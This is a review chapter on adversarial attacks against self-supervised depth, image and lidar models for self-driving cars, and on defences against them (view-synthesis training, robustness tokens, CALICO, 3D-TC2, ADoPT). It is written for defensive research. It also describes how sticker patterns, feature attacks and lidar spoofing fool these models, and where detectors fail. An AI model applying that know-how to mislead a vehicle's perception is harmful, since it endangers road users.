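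In KITTI, the cameras are 0.54 metres apart. With an assumed focal length of 700 pixels, a car 10 metres away shifts by about 38 pixels between the images. If the network wrongly estimates 16 metres, the software expects a shift of only 24 pixels. It therefore copies colours from 14 pixels away from the correct position, and the rebuilt car looks distorted.

A single camera can also provide the pair, as two successive frames of a video. A second network then estimates how the camera moved between them.

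### Adding an attacked car to both images

Ordinary adversarial training needs the correct answer for each attacked image, but self-supervised depth models are trained without depth labels. Cheng and colleagues solved this by pasting a car into both images at a distance they chose.

They treat a photograph of the car's rear as a flat board with the car's true width and height. The board's centre is z₀ metres from the first camera, and the board is turned by an angle α. A point on it that lies s metres to the side of the centre and h metres above or below it has the position

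x = s cos α, y = h, z = z₀ + s sin α

The software projects this point into the first image and places it fB/z pixels further left in the second. The pasted car therefore shifts between the images as a real car at that distance would. The team varied the street scene, the distance (5 to 10 metres) and the angle (−30 to 30 degrees).

The car's position in the second image has to match the actual distance between the cameras. When the team placed the car as if the cameras were only 0.27 metres apart, the trained network blurred the car's outline in its depth estimates.

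Next, the software searches for a harmful pattern on the car by minimising

E[ (1/D)² ] + P

The average E covers many scenes, distances and angles. A larger estimated depth D makes the first term smaller, so the search favours patterns that make the car seem far away. The penalty P grows with the number of altered pixels. The pattern may cover at most a tenth of the car's image but can change those pixels by any amount, as a sticker can.

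Only the depth network's input image carries the pattern. The software uses the estimated depths to rebuild the first view and compares the result with a clean version of that view. The network can reduce the remaining error only by estimating the right distance despite the pattern.

### Errors with and without the defence

The team fine-tuned two published networks, Monodepth2 and DepthHints, and compared its method with two alternatives that also train on attacked cars. The first trains the network to reproduce the depths that the original network estimated for the clean image. The second is a contrastive method that trains the network's feature extractor to produce similar features for the clean and attacked images.

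The table shows the results for Monodepth2. The attack rows give the average change in estimated depth that the pattern caused, and the last row gives the ordinary error on KITTI images. All three defences were trained on patterns that covered up to a tenth of the car.

| Test | Original network | View synthesis | Copied depths | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern on 1/10 of the pixels | 6.08 m | 0.25 m | 0.94 m | 1.75 m |
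| Pattern on 1/3 of the pixels | 9.99 m | 0.52 m | 2.08 m | 2.65 m |
| Every pixel, up to 10% of the colour range | 11.68 m | 1.53 m | 2.53 m | 12.74 m |
| Every pixel, up to 20% of the colour range | 17.10 m | 3.46 m | 6.14 m | 20.14 m |
| Published patch attack | 2.71 m | 0.39 m | 1.35 m | 6.40 m |
| No attack | 2.13 m | 2.16 m | 2.16 m | 3.22 m |

An error of 6 metres could make a car 10 metres away seem just beyond the braking distance from 30 miles per hour. View synthesis reduced the error to 0.25 metres and hardly affected ordinary accuracy. The introduction to the 2023 paper compares this with 1.18 metres for the version that used copied depths, but that version had trained on a different type of pattern. When both versions trained on the same type, the error with copied depths was 0.94 metres.

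On DepthHints, the same attack caused an error of 3.19 metres without the defence and 0.27 metres with it. The defence raised the model's error without an attack from 2.02 to 2.12 metres. Fine-tuning took about 10 hours on one GPU. Training Monodepth2 from scratch took about 70 hours and made it more resistant, but raised its error without an attack to 2.47 metres.

The team computed new patterns for each hardened network using full (white-box) access to it, which gives stronger evidence than reusing patterns made for the original network. The attack figures compare each network's estimate only with its own estimate for the clean scene. A network that always placed the car at the same wrong distance would score well, so the ordinary error matters too.

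### Where the resistance came from

Self-supervised training without attacked images did not protect Monodepth2 and DepthHints. Both had learned depth through view synthesis, and the attacks still caused errors of several metres in their depth estimates.

Most of the improvement comes from training on attacked images. This training reduced the error from 6.08 metres to 0.94 with copied depths as the target and to 0.75 with measured depths, each about nine tenths of the reduction that view synthesis achieved. The choice of target still matters, since view synthesis reduced the error to 0.25 metres, a third of the error with measured depths. But view synthesis computes its loss from differences between images, while the other two methods use squared depth errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training without labels.

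The type of attack used in training made a similar difference. The network's error under the sticker-like pattern was 0.82 metres when it trained on small changes to every pixel, and the same when it trained on street images with the patterns placed directly on them, without a pasted-in car. Cheng and colleagues do not report results for a network trained on the pasted cars without any pattern, which would show how much the additional cars alone helped.

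### Other objects and a printed patch

The attacked object in training was always the same black SUV, and the protection was weaker for objects the network had not trained on. Under the same kind of attack, the error was 0.65 metres for a blue saloon, 1.41 for a white saloon, 1.57 for a grey SUV and 1.62 for a traffic barrier. The original network's errors for these objects ranged from 4.3 to 6.4 metres. The contrastive defence had a lower error for the barrier, 0.81 metres.

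Cheng and colleagues also tried a simulated laser beam. It changed the original network's estimates by 0.51 metres and the hardened network's by 0.49. The beam was a weak attack even on the original network, but the defence barely reduced its effect, perhaps because the training had not included such changes.

In a physical test, a car with a printed patch on its rear drove on real roads. The patch left a hole in the original network's depth map where part of the car should have been, but the hardened network's map did not have this hole. The studies show this in pictures and a video but give no error figures. Both networks processed the same scenes, so the patch was apparently not redesigned to attack the hardened one.

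The team argues that physical attacks should be easier to resist than digital ones because printing, distance and light weaken a pattern. This is plausible for patterns like those used in training, but the pasted cars were flat, and the method did not accurately model glare, reflections or shadows.

### General-purpose image models

Depth networks learn one task, but self-supervised learning can also produce an image model that serves many. Meta's DINOv2, trained on 142 million images, is a widely used example. A "student" network learns to match the output of a "teacher" network that receives a different view of the same image, and to predict hidden parts of the image. Engineers can then leave the trained model, or backbone, unchanged and train a small additional network, or head, for each task.

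Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested whether this kind of pre-training helps against attacks. They compared seven self-supervised models, including DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with one supervised model, which had learned from labels. All had the same basic architecture and were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table shows scores before and after attack, with the backbone unchanged, for the supervised model and four of the self-supervised ones.

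| Model | Classification | Segmentation | Person detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.1 → 34.5 | 74.2 → 16.5 | 86.1 → 18.0 |
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 → 40.5 | 76.2 → 19.9 | 87.3 → 18.5 |
| DINO | 75.3 → 34.2 | 77.0 → 18.9 | 87.6 → 22.0 |
| SwAV | 75.3 → 32.6 | 76.5 → 19.2 | 86.6 → 20.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 → 32.1 | 75.6 → 19.3 | 87.7 → 13.1 |

Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised models generally resist attacks on classification better than the supervised model. MoCoV3 and three models not in the table did, but DINO, SwAV and SimCLR scored slightly lower than the supervised model under attack. In segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, all eight models lost roughly three quarters of their score. Results were similarly poor on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The segmentation results are more relevant to driving than the classification scores because a car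 needs to locate objects as well as name them.

The ranking also depended on architecture. DINO lost 55% of its classification accuracy in the version above but 42% as a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. MoCoV3's loss instead rose from 46% to 51%. The study included only one supervised model, and its self-supervised models differed in several other ways, so it cannot show that small differences result from the absence of labels.

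Fine-tuning the whole model for a new classification task further weakened the link with pre-training. For attacks designed for individual images, a model's resistance before fine-tuning hardly predicted its resistance after, with a rank correlation of 0.12. For universal attacks, which use one pattern for all images, the correlation was still 0.88. A company that fine-tunes a backbone therefore has to test the finished model.

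### Tolerance of blur and resistance to attack

A self-supervised model's tolerance of damaged images does not necessarily make it more resistant to attack. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that several self-supervised models, including DINO, tolerate image corruption better. Other earlier work found that DINO's training protected no better against attacks on classification than ordinary supervised training.

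In one experiment, researchers attached heads for classification and segmentation to a small DINOv2 model. The system coped with changes such as blurring, flipping and image compression, but failed against attacks designed for each task. These attacks typically changed a pixel by about 1% of the brightness range.

The team also designed an attack that does not require the head. It looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

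cos( F(x) − m, F(x′) − m )

where F(x) stands for the backbone's features for the original image and m is the average over many images. Lowering the cosine turns the features away from their original direction, much as the camouflage by Kong and colleagues does with a driving model. Every head receives the damaged features, so one altered image can disrupt several tasks at once. An attacker can download DINOv2 and compute the change without knowing what a company has built on top of it.

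These changes cover the whole image, so an attacker would have to alter the data between the camera and the model or find a physical equivalent. The experiments expose a weakness in the features, but they do not show that a sticker beside the road could exploit it.

### Robustness tokens

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers, called a token. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, add ten learned tokens to this sequence and leave the model itself unchanged. The tokens r maximise

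cos( F(r, x), F(x) ) + cos( F(r, x′), F(x) )

The first term keeps the features of a clean image x close to what they were without the tokens. The second pulls the features of an attacked image x′ towards those of the clean one. Neither term needs human labels. Training used only 1,600 images and levelled off within 200 steps, because it adjusted just the ten tokens.

The table shows classification accuracy on ImageNet for four sizes of DINOv2. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 of 255 steps.

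| Model size | Clean, without tokens | Clean, with tokens | Attack, without tokens | Attack, with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Base | 83.4% | 83.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Large | 85.5% | 84.2% | 0.3% | 62.9% |
| Giant | 85.2% | 85.6% | 0.3% | 63.1% |

Without the tokens, a barely visible change to an image made DINOv2's classifications almost useless. The tokens restored much of the accuracy, with little loss on clean images. Segmentation recovered less, with its score under attack rising from 3–5 to 21–25, about half the clean score.

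All these attacks targeted the model without its tokens. Pulfer and colleagues call them white-box because the attacker has full knowledge of the public model, but they assume the tokens remain secret. The results therefore apply to an attacker who uses the public DINOv2 as a substitute, not to an adaptive attacker who includes the tokens when computing the attack.

Keeping the tokens secret would be difficult because every car with the model would have to store them. An attacker who broke into the car's computer, as Tencent's researchers did with a Tesla, could copy them. Because training takes little compute, an attacker could also train a similar set and design a pattern that defeats it. Researchers would need to test whether that pattern also defeats the original tokens.

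### What is missing for road signs

None of these studies tested attacks on road signs, so they do not show whether self-supervised sign recognition can withstand printed stickers. The earlier test of LAMDA on an altered speed limit sign does not show what self-supervised training contributes either, because LAMDA's knowledge came from a vision-language model.

The success with depth does not carry over directly to recognising signs, because view synthesis trains a network to estimate where a surface is, not what it means. A sticker on a stop sign appears at the same place on the sign in both images, so the network could estimate the sign's distance perfectly while a classifier still mistook it for a speed limit sign.

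A sign classifier would need a different training signal, such as one that keeps the features of clean and altered signs similar. A similar contrastive method raised Monodepth2's error without an attack by more than a metre, although a classifier might lose less accuracy. The test would also have to use printed patterns designed against the finished classifier and filmed throughout a car's approach.

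## Self-supervised lidar and camera-lidar models under attack

Self-supervised pre-training can cover a car's lidar as well as its camera. In *CALICO*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2023) pre-trained both parts of a bird's-eye-view model, then tested the finished detector against false lidar points. They reused the attack from the 2020 study, also led by Jiachen Sun, that fooled lidar detectors with the sparse points of partly hidden cars.

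### How CALICO learns from unlabelled drives

CALICO trains the lidar network first. Software groups nearby lidar points into regions, without anyone having to draw boxes around objects. A parked car, a pedestrian and a bush will usually form separate regions, so the regions show where objects probably are but not what they are.

The software then makes two views of the same scan, for instance by rotating it, and trains the network to minimise a loss that in simplified form is

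L_lidar = aL_region + bL_point

Both terms are contrastive losses. L_region matches items that belong to the same region in the two views, such as the parked car, which helps the network separate objects. L_point matches the same single point in both views, which helps the network represent the scene as a whole. The weights a and b set the balance between the two terms.

The second stage is distillation, which means training one network to reproduce what another has learned. Here the lidar network is the teacher and the camera network the student. For place i in the top-down grid, the simplified loss is

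L_camera = −log [ exp(s(cᵢ, lᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(cᵢ, lⱼ)/τ) ]

where cᵢ is the camera feature at that place, lᵢ the lidar feature at the same place, s their similarity and τ a constant. The sum covers the lidar features at all the places j in the comparison. The loss is small if the camera feature resembles the lidar feature from its own place more than those from elsewhere. The regions from the first stage direct this training towards places that probably contain objects.

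A shorter round of training with labels then turns the two networks into a detector. Neither this round nor the pre-training includes an attack. In one comparison on nuScenes, pre-training raised the dataset's overall detection score from 37.4 to 47.9.

### A gain of 45.3%, relative or absolute

For the spoofing test, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the model on half of the labelled nuScenes training data. They inserted recorded attack traces of 60, 100 and 200 points into the lidar data to make a false object appear 10 metres ahead of the car. They report that CALICO improved robustness against this attack by 45.3%.

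The paper's text does not state whether this is a relative reduction in the attack's success rate or a difference in percentage points. The table shows how much the two interpretations differ, using invented success rates for a model without the pre-training.

| Success rate without pre-training | With pre-training, if the gain is relative | With pre-training, if the gain is in points |
|---|---|---|
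| 80% | 43.8% | 34.7% |
| 60% | 32.8% | 14.7% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 4.7% |
| 40% | 21.9% | Impossible |

Elsewhere in the paper, a percent sign marks a difference in points. The "10.5%" gain in the detection score, for example, is 47.9 minus 37.4. This supports the absolute reading in the last column, but a gain of 45.3 points is possible only if the attack succeeded at least 45.3% of the time beforehand, and other studies found much lower rates under related conditions. Hallyburton and colleagues measured less than 5% on three of their four camera-lidar models. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a study of spoofing detection, reported that sparse injection of up to 64 lidar points succeeded less than 21% of the time on nuScenes. These studies used other detectors, so they do not settle which reading is right. The direction of the effect is clear, but a reader cannot safely work out from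 the 45.3% how many attacks still succeed.

The paper also reports a 12.8% gain under distribution shift, meaning that the test data differ from the training data, in this case through corruption. This calculation is also unclear, because Sun and colleagues give CALICO's error on corrupted data as 78.2% of that of a model trained from scratch, a reduction of 21.8%, and do not show how they get from this to 12.8%. The figure does not measure performance under attack.

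### Whether the model relies less on lidar

Sun and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes the model rely more evenly on its two sensors. A detector that depends mainly on lidar will treat a false cluster of points as a real object even if the camera image shows an empty road. If the camera network has learned useful features, the detector gives the image more weight.

In the simplified fusion layer described earlier, the error that an attack causes is proportional to the weight of the attacked sensor. Suppose pre-training shifts the weights from 0.2 for the camera and 0.8 for the lidar to 0.5 each. The same false lidar points then cause an error 37.5% smaller, but a patch that changes the camera feature by Δ causes an error of 0.5Δ instead of 0.2Δ. A more even balance could therefore make the car less vulnerable to lidar spoofing but more vulnerable to adversarial patches. Tu and colleagues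 found that image features were much easier to corrupt than lidar features in their rooftop-object attacks.

The balance between sensors is a plausible explanation for CALICO's result, partly because the most obvious alternative, the greater accuracy that came from pre-training, is weak. In Sun and colleagues' 2020 study, the attack succeeded more often as the detectors improved during training, and the more accurate detectors in the ATLAS tests also accepted more false cars. But the spoofing test alone cannot confirm the sensor-balance explanation, since a lidar network that had learned to represent objects differently might also reject sparse clusters. Attacking the same model through its camera would help to distinguish these two possibilities, because only greater reliance on the camera should make the model more vulnerable to that attack.

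### Attacks outside the CALICO test

The test used one kind of injection, with at most 200 points. Newer spoofing equipment can inject enough points into an old lidar's data to imitate a whole car, so CALICO's resistance to a sparse fake may not extend to one that looks complete.

The CALICO paper did not test removal attacks, in which a laser erases a real car's points. A model that relies more on the camera might still detect the car, so CALICO could have an advantage here too. Its gain against injection attacks is not evidence of this, because in the ATLAS tests the detectors that best resisted removal were among those most easily fooled by false cars.

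The test also did not cover camera patches or coordinated attacks on both sensors. Testing the frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues would be particularly informative, because it places false lidar points in line with a real car. The camera detects a vehicle in that direction, so relying more on the image may give little protection.

Nobody adapted the attack to CALICO. The traces came from a method that is older than CALICO and needs no access to the target. An attacker with a copy of the model could at least try many traces and positions and keep those that work. The result therefore suggests that a known attack becomes less effective, which has some practical value, but it doesn't show how the model would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

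As of late 2026, no published work appears to have repeated CALICO's test on a newer self-supervised model or extended it to these attacks. AD-L-JEPA, a 2025 method that trains a lidar network to predict the features of hidden parts of a scan, was apparently not tested against spoofing. Developers of such methods normally report detection accuracy and how many labels the methods save. When they examine robustness, they may add artificial fog, snow or noise to the scans, which tests only resistance to corruption. CALICO's 45.3% thus remains an isolated result from the team that designed both the model and the test.

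### Checking whether a detected object has a history

Software can also look for spoofing separately, without changing the detector. A real car 8 metres ahead on an open road was somewhere nearby a tenth of a second ago, and its earlier movement roughly determines where it should be now. A false object that appears in one scan has no such history.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) builds a check called 3D-TC2 on this idea. An ordinary detector, either PointPillars or SECOND, draws boxes around the objects in the current scan. In parallel, a network called MotionNet predicts the current scene from earlier scans alone, by default the previous 20. It outputs a top-down grid with each cell labelled as vehicle, bike, pedestrian, other or background.

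The software then flattens each box onto this grid and counts the cells inside it. Suppose the detector reports a car whose box covers 40 cells. If MotionNet predicted a vehicle in 33 of them and background in 7, the detection passes the check. If it predicted background in 38, there was probably no car approaching that spot, and the software raises an alarm.

The team inserted a false object about 8 metres ahead of the car in each of 362 nuScenes scans, using up to 200 points per object. The table shows how many of these false objects the detector accepted as real, and what share of those the check then identified as false.

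| False object | Accepted by PointPillars | Share identified | Accepted by SECOND | Share identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 353 of 362 | 98.6% | 349 of 362 | 98.3% |
| Pedestrian | 325 of 362 | 56.9% | 158 of 362 | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | 341 of 362 | 95.0% | 343 of 362 | 45.8% |

The check worked very well for cars and poorly for pedestrians. You et al. attribute the poor results on smaller objects to MotionNet, which classifies only about 77% of pedestrians and 19% of cyclists correctly. This cannot be the whole reason, because a network that often fails to recognise real pedestrians should cause many false alarms but should still predict an empty road where an attacker inserts a fake pedestrian.

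The 95% for cyclists also overstates how well the check works. In ordinary scans, MotionNet assigned the cyclist category to only 12 of the 989 cells inside the cyclist boxes that PointPillars drew near the car. A check based on a model that rarely predicts cyclists will flag most false ones, but it will probably flag real ones too. You et al. do not report how often the check raises an alarm on ordinary scans, which a manufacturer would need to know before letting alarms influence driving.

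With PointPillars, the whole process took about 24 milliseconds per scan, including 5 for the check itself. Comparing the cells involves no learning. The detector and MotionNet both learned their categories from human labels, so 3D-TC2 is not a self-supervised defence.

### Checking the points themselves

Cho and colleagues' method, ADoPT, works directly on the lidar points instead of the detector's boxes, because a missing or badly fitting box spoils any check based on it. ADoPT estimates how the points move without human labels.

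A small neural network computes the scene flow, the movement of every point from one scan to the next. Many flow networks learn from a large collection of recorded drives beforehand, some of them by self-supervision, but they may struggle with scenes unlike those in the collection. ADoPT instead adjusts its network afresh for each pair of scans while the car is driving, in 30 steps. If v(p) is the estimated movement of point p, the network minimises

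L = D + 2H

D is the sum of the squared distances from each moved point to the nearest point in the next scan, and from each point in that scan to the nearest moved point. H is the average of ‖v(p) − v(p′)‖² over pairs of points in the same cluster. It keeps the points of one object moving together.

During an attack, D alone may pull the points of a real car towards a false car in the new scan, because the false car offers many new points to match. H penalises this because it would split the real car's cluster. Replacing this loss with a density-based distance lowered the detection rate from 97.2% to 94.8% for false cars and from 98.3% to 92.9% for false cyclists.

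ADoPT then uses the estimated movements to shift the points of the last ten scans to where they should be now. It merges them with the new scan, groups the result into clusters and deletes every cluster that contains any old points. In an ordinary scene, almost nothing should remain. In one attacked scene with 53 clusters, only the false car remained.

Comparing the scans by the distance between their points worked much less well than using ADoPT's cluster score. A standard distance measure averaged 0.11 for ordinary scans and 0.13 for attacked ones, and it varied widely with the road. The cluster score averaged 4.3 for ordinary scans and 35.3 for attacked ones, so the team could set an alarm threshold of 15.

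### Detection rates and false alarms

Cho and colleagues compared ADoPT with 3D-TC2 and CARLO, the 2020 defence that checks whether laser beams pass through a detected car. They took their dense attacks from the 3D-TC2 study. The sparse attack used at most 64 points to imitate a car in 355 scans. A false alarm is an ordinary scan that the software wrongly classified as attacked.

| Measure | ADoPT | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | CARLO |
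|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense test: false alarms | 4.5% | 20.7% | 19.6% | 47.2% |
| Dense test: false cars found | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 48.0% |
| Dense test: false pedestrians found | 95.2% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| Dense test: false cyclists found | 98.3% | 95.0% | 45.8% | 49.4% |
| Sparse test: false alarms | 9.3% | 16.6% | 16.3% | 47.9% |
| Sparse test: false cars found | 85.4% | 53.5% | 84.2% | 54.4% |

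CARLO performed no better than chance in the dense test, although its inventors had reported detecting about 95% of false cars. Part of the difference may arise because the inventors measured errors per object, whereas Cho and colleagues counted a whole scan as a false alarm if the defence wrongly rejected any object in it. A defence that wrongly rejects each object 3% of the time, independently, would raise at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46% of scans containing 20 objects. The dataset and detectors also differed from those in the 2020 tests.

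ADoPT's clearest advantages over 3D-TC2 are its results with pedestrians and its lower number of false alarms. 3D-TC2 was slightly better for cars in the dense test. However, the two methods' rates are not perfectly comparable, because 3D-TC2's dense detection figures match those of its original study, which counted only false objects that the detector had accepted.

Even the lowest false-alarm rate is too high for a car to brake at every alarm. At ten scans a second, 4.5% means a false alarm every 2.2 seconds on average, and 9.3% means nearly one a second. The car could brake only after several alarms in a row, but false alarms with a lasting cause, such as a badly estimated movement, might also repeat.

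The results may also look somewhat better than they would on a road because Cho and colleagues tuned ADoPT's settings separately for each type of attack, choosing the best compromise between detections and false alarms. For dense attacks, a cluster needed at least 17 points lying close together. For sparse attacks, it needed only 9 points, and the distance limit was three times as large. On a road, the type of attack would not be known in advance, so a car would need one compromise for both types or would have to run the check twice.

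Speed is the greatest practical obstacle. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds to process a scan, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels 28 metres, almost twice its braking distance. Merging nearby points into larger cells cut the processing time to 0.7 seconds, or about 9 metres of travel, but reduced detection accuracy to roughly 87% of its original level. The team proposes training the flow network in advance and adapting it briefly to each new scan, which might make ADoPT faster.

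### Attacks that last longer than one scan

Both studies placed the false object in a single scan. Such an object is the easiest kind to detect by comparison with earlier scans. It is also the least dangerous to a car, because trackers usually wait for several detections before they accept an object. An attacker who wants the car to brake has to keep the false object in place over several scans, and the later scans are then compared with earlier ones that also contain it.

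In ADoPT, false points from one scan become old points in the next. If the software misses a false car the first time, the new false points form a cluster with the old ones, and it dismisses that cluster as genuine. Cho and colleagues propose removing suspicious points as soon as they are detected, so that they never enter the history. In the single-scan tests, however, ADoPT missed 2.8% of dense false cars and 14.6% of sparse ones, and a longer attack could start from any of these misses. The 2.1-second delay is also a problem, because about 20 new scans arrive before the first result is ready.

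An attacker can also avoid making a false car appear suddenly. Real cars enter the lidar's range or emerge from behind a lorry with no recorded history, so a check has to accept some new objects. A false car that starts far away and approaches at a believable speed might look like ordinary traffic. Hallyburton and colleagues got a steadily moving false car past their tracker in this way. The 3D-TC2 study assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, but its experiments did not include an attack that used this knowledge to build up a false history.

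ADoPT fails most often when false points touch a real object, because the software then treats both as one cluster. Cho and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway. That is reasonable for a false car beside a parked one. But an attacker might also use false points to extend the rear of the car in front towards the victim, which could make the gap seem several metres shorter and cause hard braking.

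Neither study tested attacks that hide real objects. You and colleagues expect 3D-TC2 to detect an object that vanishes abruptly, but not one that was hidden from the start, because its predictions come from the same lidar data. A laser that begins erasing a pedestrian's points 110 metres away, as in the roadside tests by Sato and colleagues, might leave no earlier sighting to compare with later scans.
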